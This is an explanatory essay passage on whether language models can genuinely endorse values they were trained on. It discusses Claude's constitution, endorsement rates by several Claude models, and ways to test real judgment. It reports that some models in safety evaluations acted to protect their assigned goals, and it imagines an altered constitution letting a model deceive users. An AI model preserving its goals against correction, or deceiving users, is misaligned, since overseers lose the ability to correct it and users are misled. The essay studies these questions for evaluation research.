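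Suppose a model did have a representation that worked like the donor's concern, with strength 1 for one child and 4 for a thousand. Steering adds the same amount in every situation. If it added 2, the concern would be 3 for one child and 6 for a thousand, so a thousand children would get twice as much concern as one child, instead of four times as much. With the donor's odds, the hospital would score 2.7 and the campaign 0.06. To make the concern follow multiplication, engineers would have to change how it responds to numbers, perhaps by training the model on many examples with different numbers of victims. They might find it easier to have the model do the multiplication and leave its representations of emotion alone.

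### Can a model endorse the values it was given?

Some developers want a model to regard its values as its own as well as act on them. *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes the character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and to endorse. Several earlier Claude models contributed to the document, but Anthropic could not consult the future models that it would train on it.

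Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes the constitution as a crucial part of training. The company hopes that explaining its reasons will make Claude more likely to adopt good values, though it warns that Claude's outputs may not always reflect them. Reasons could help if a model can apply them to cases that no rule covers. But a model that has learned to repeat a good argument for honesty might still be unaffected by it, much as the donor can recite the case for multiplying without feeling differently.

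Anthropic gave four of its models the full text of Claude's constitution and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the document, according to an online summary also titled *Claude's Constitution*. Claude Mythos Preview endorsed it in the first sentence of every response. Claude Opus 4.6 also endorsed it consistently, but only after working through some tensions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48 percent of its responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16 percent.

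The summary points out that these answers are circular. If training on a document makes a model approve of it, the model's approval can't show that the document is right or that an earlier version of the model would have accepted the training. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because the company expects Claude's reasoning to draw on the human writing in its training data. Many people in that writing say that their values are truly their own, so a model can easily produce such a sentence whether or not anything in the model corresponds to endorsement.

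The lower rates for Sonnet and Haiku show that a Claude model doesn't automatically agree, but they may not reflect disagreement, since a response can discuss the document at length without giving a verdict. Despite the circularity, a model may still be able to judge its values to some extent. People get their first values from parents and teachers, and some later examine those values and give up the ones they can't defend.

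A model's behavior may be better evidence of how stable its values are than its statements about them. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) notes that in recent safety evaluations some models have acted to keep their present values or the goals they had been given. This suggests that a system can do something like preserve its goals without an explicit utility function. But protecting a value isn't the same as judging it right, as with the stamp collector who would refuse to stop caring about stamps.

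Researchers could test whether a model judges its values or merely says it approves by giving it an altered version of the document, with equally polished reasons, in which one value is subtly worse. For example, the altered value might allow the model to deceive users for their own good. If the model endorsed both versions, its endorsement of the original would be weak evidence that it had judged the values. Stroganov took a similar precaution after a model he used to check the self-written prompts found none that promoted harm. He gave it eight invented passages, five of which did promote harm, and it picked out exactly those five.

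Researchers would also need to ask the question both before and after training, and give the model's answer some influence over whether the training goes ahead. Even then, a model might object to the altered document only because it had memorized the original. Researchers could check for this by asking the model about conflicts that neither version mentions, then placing it in one to see whether it acts on the reasons it gave.
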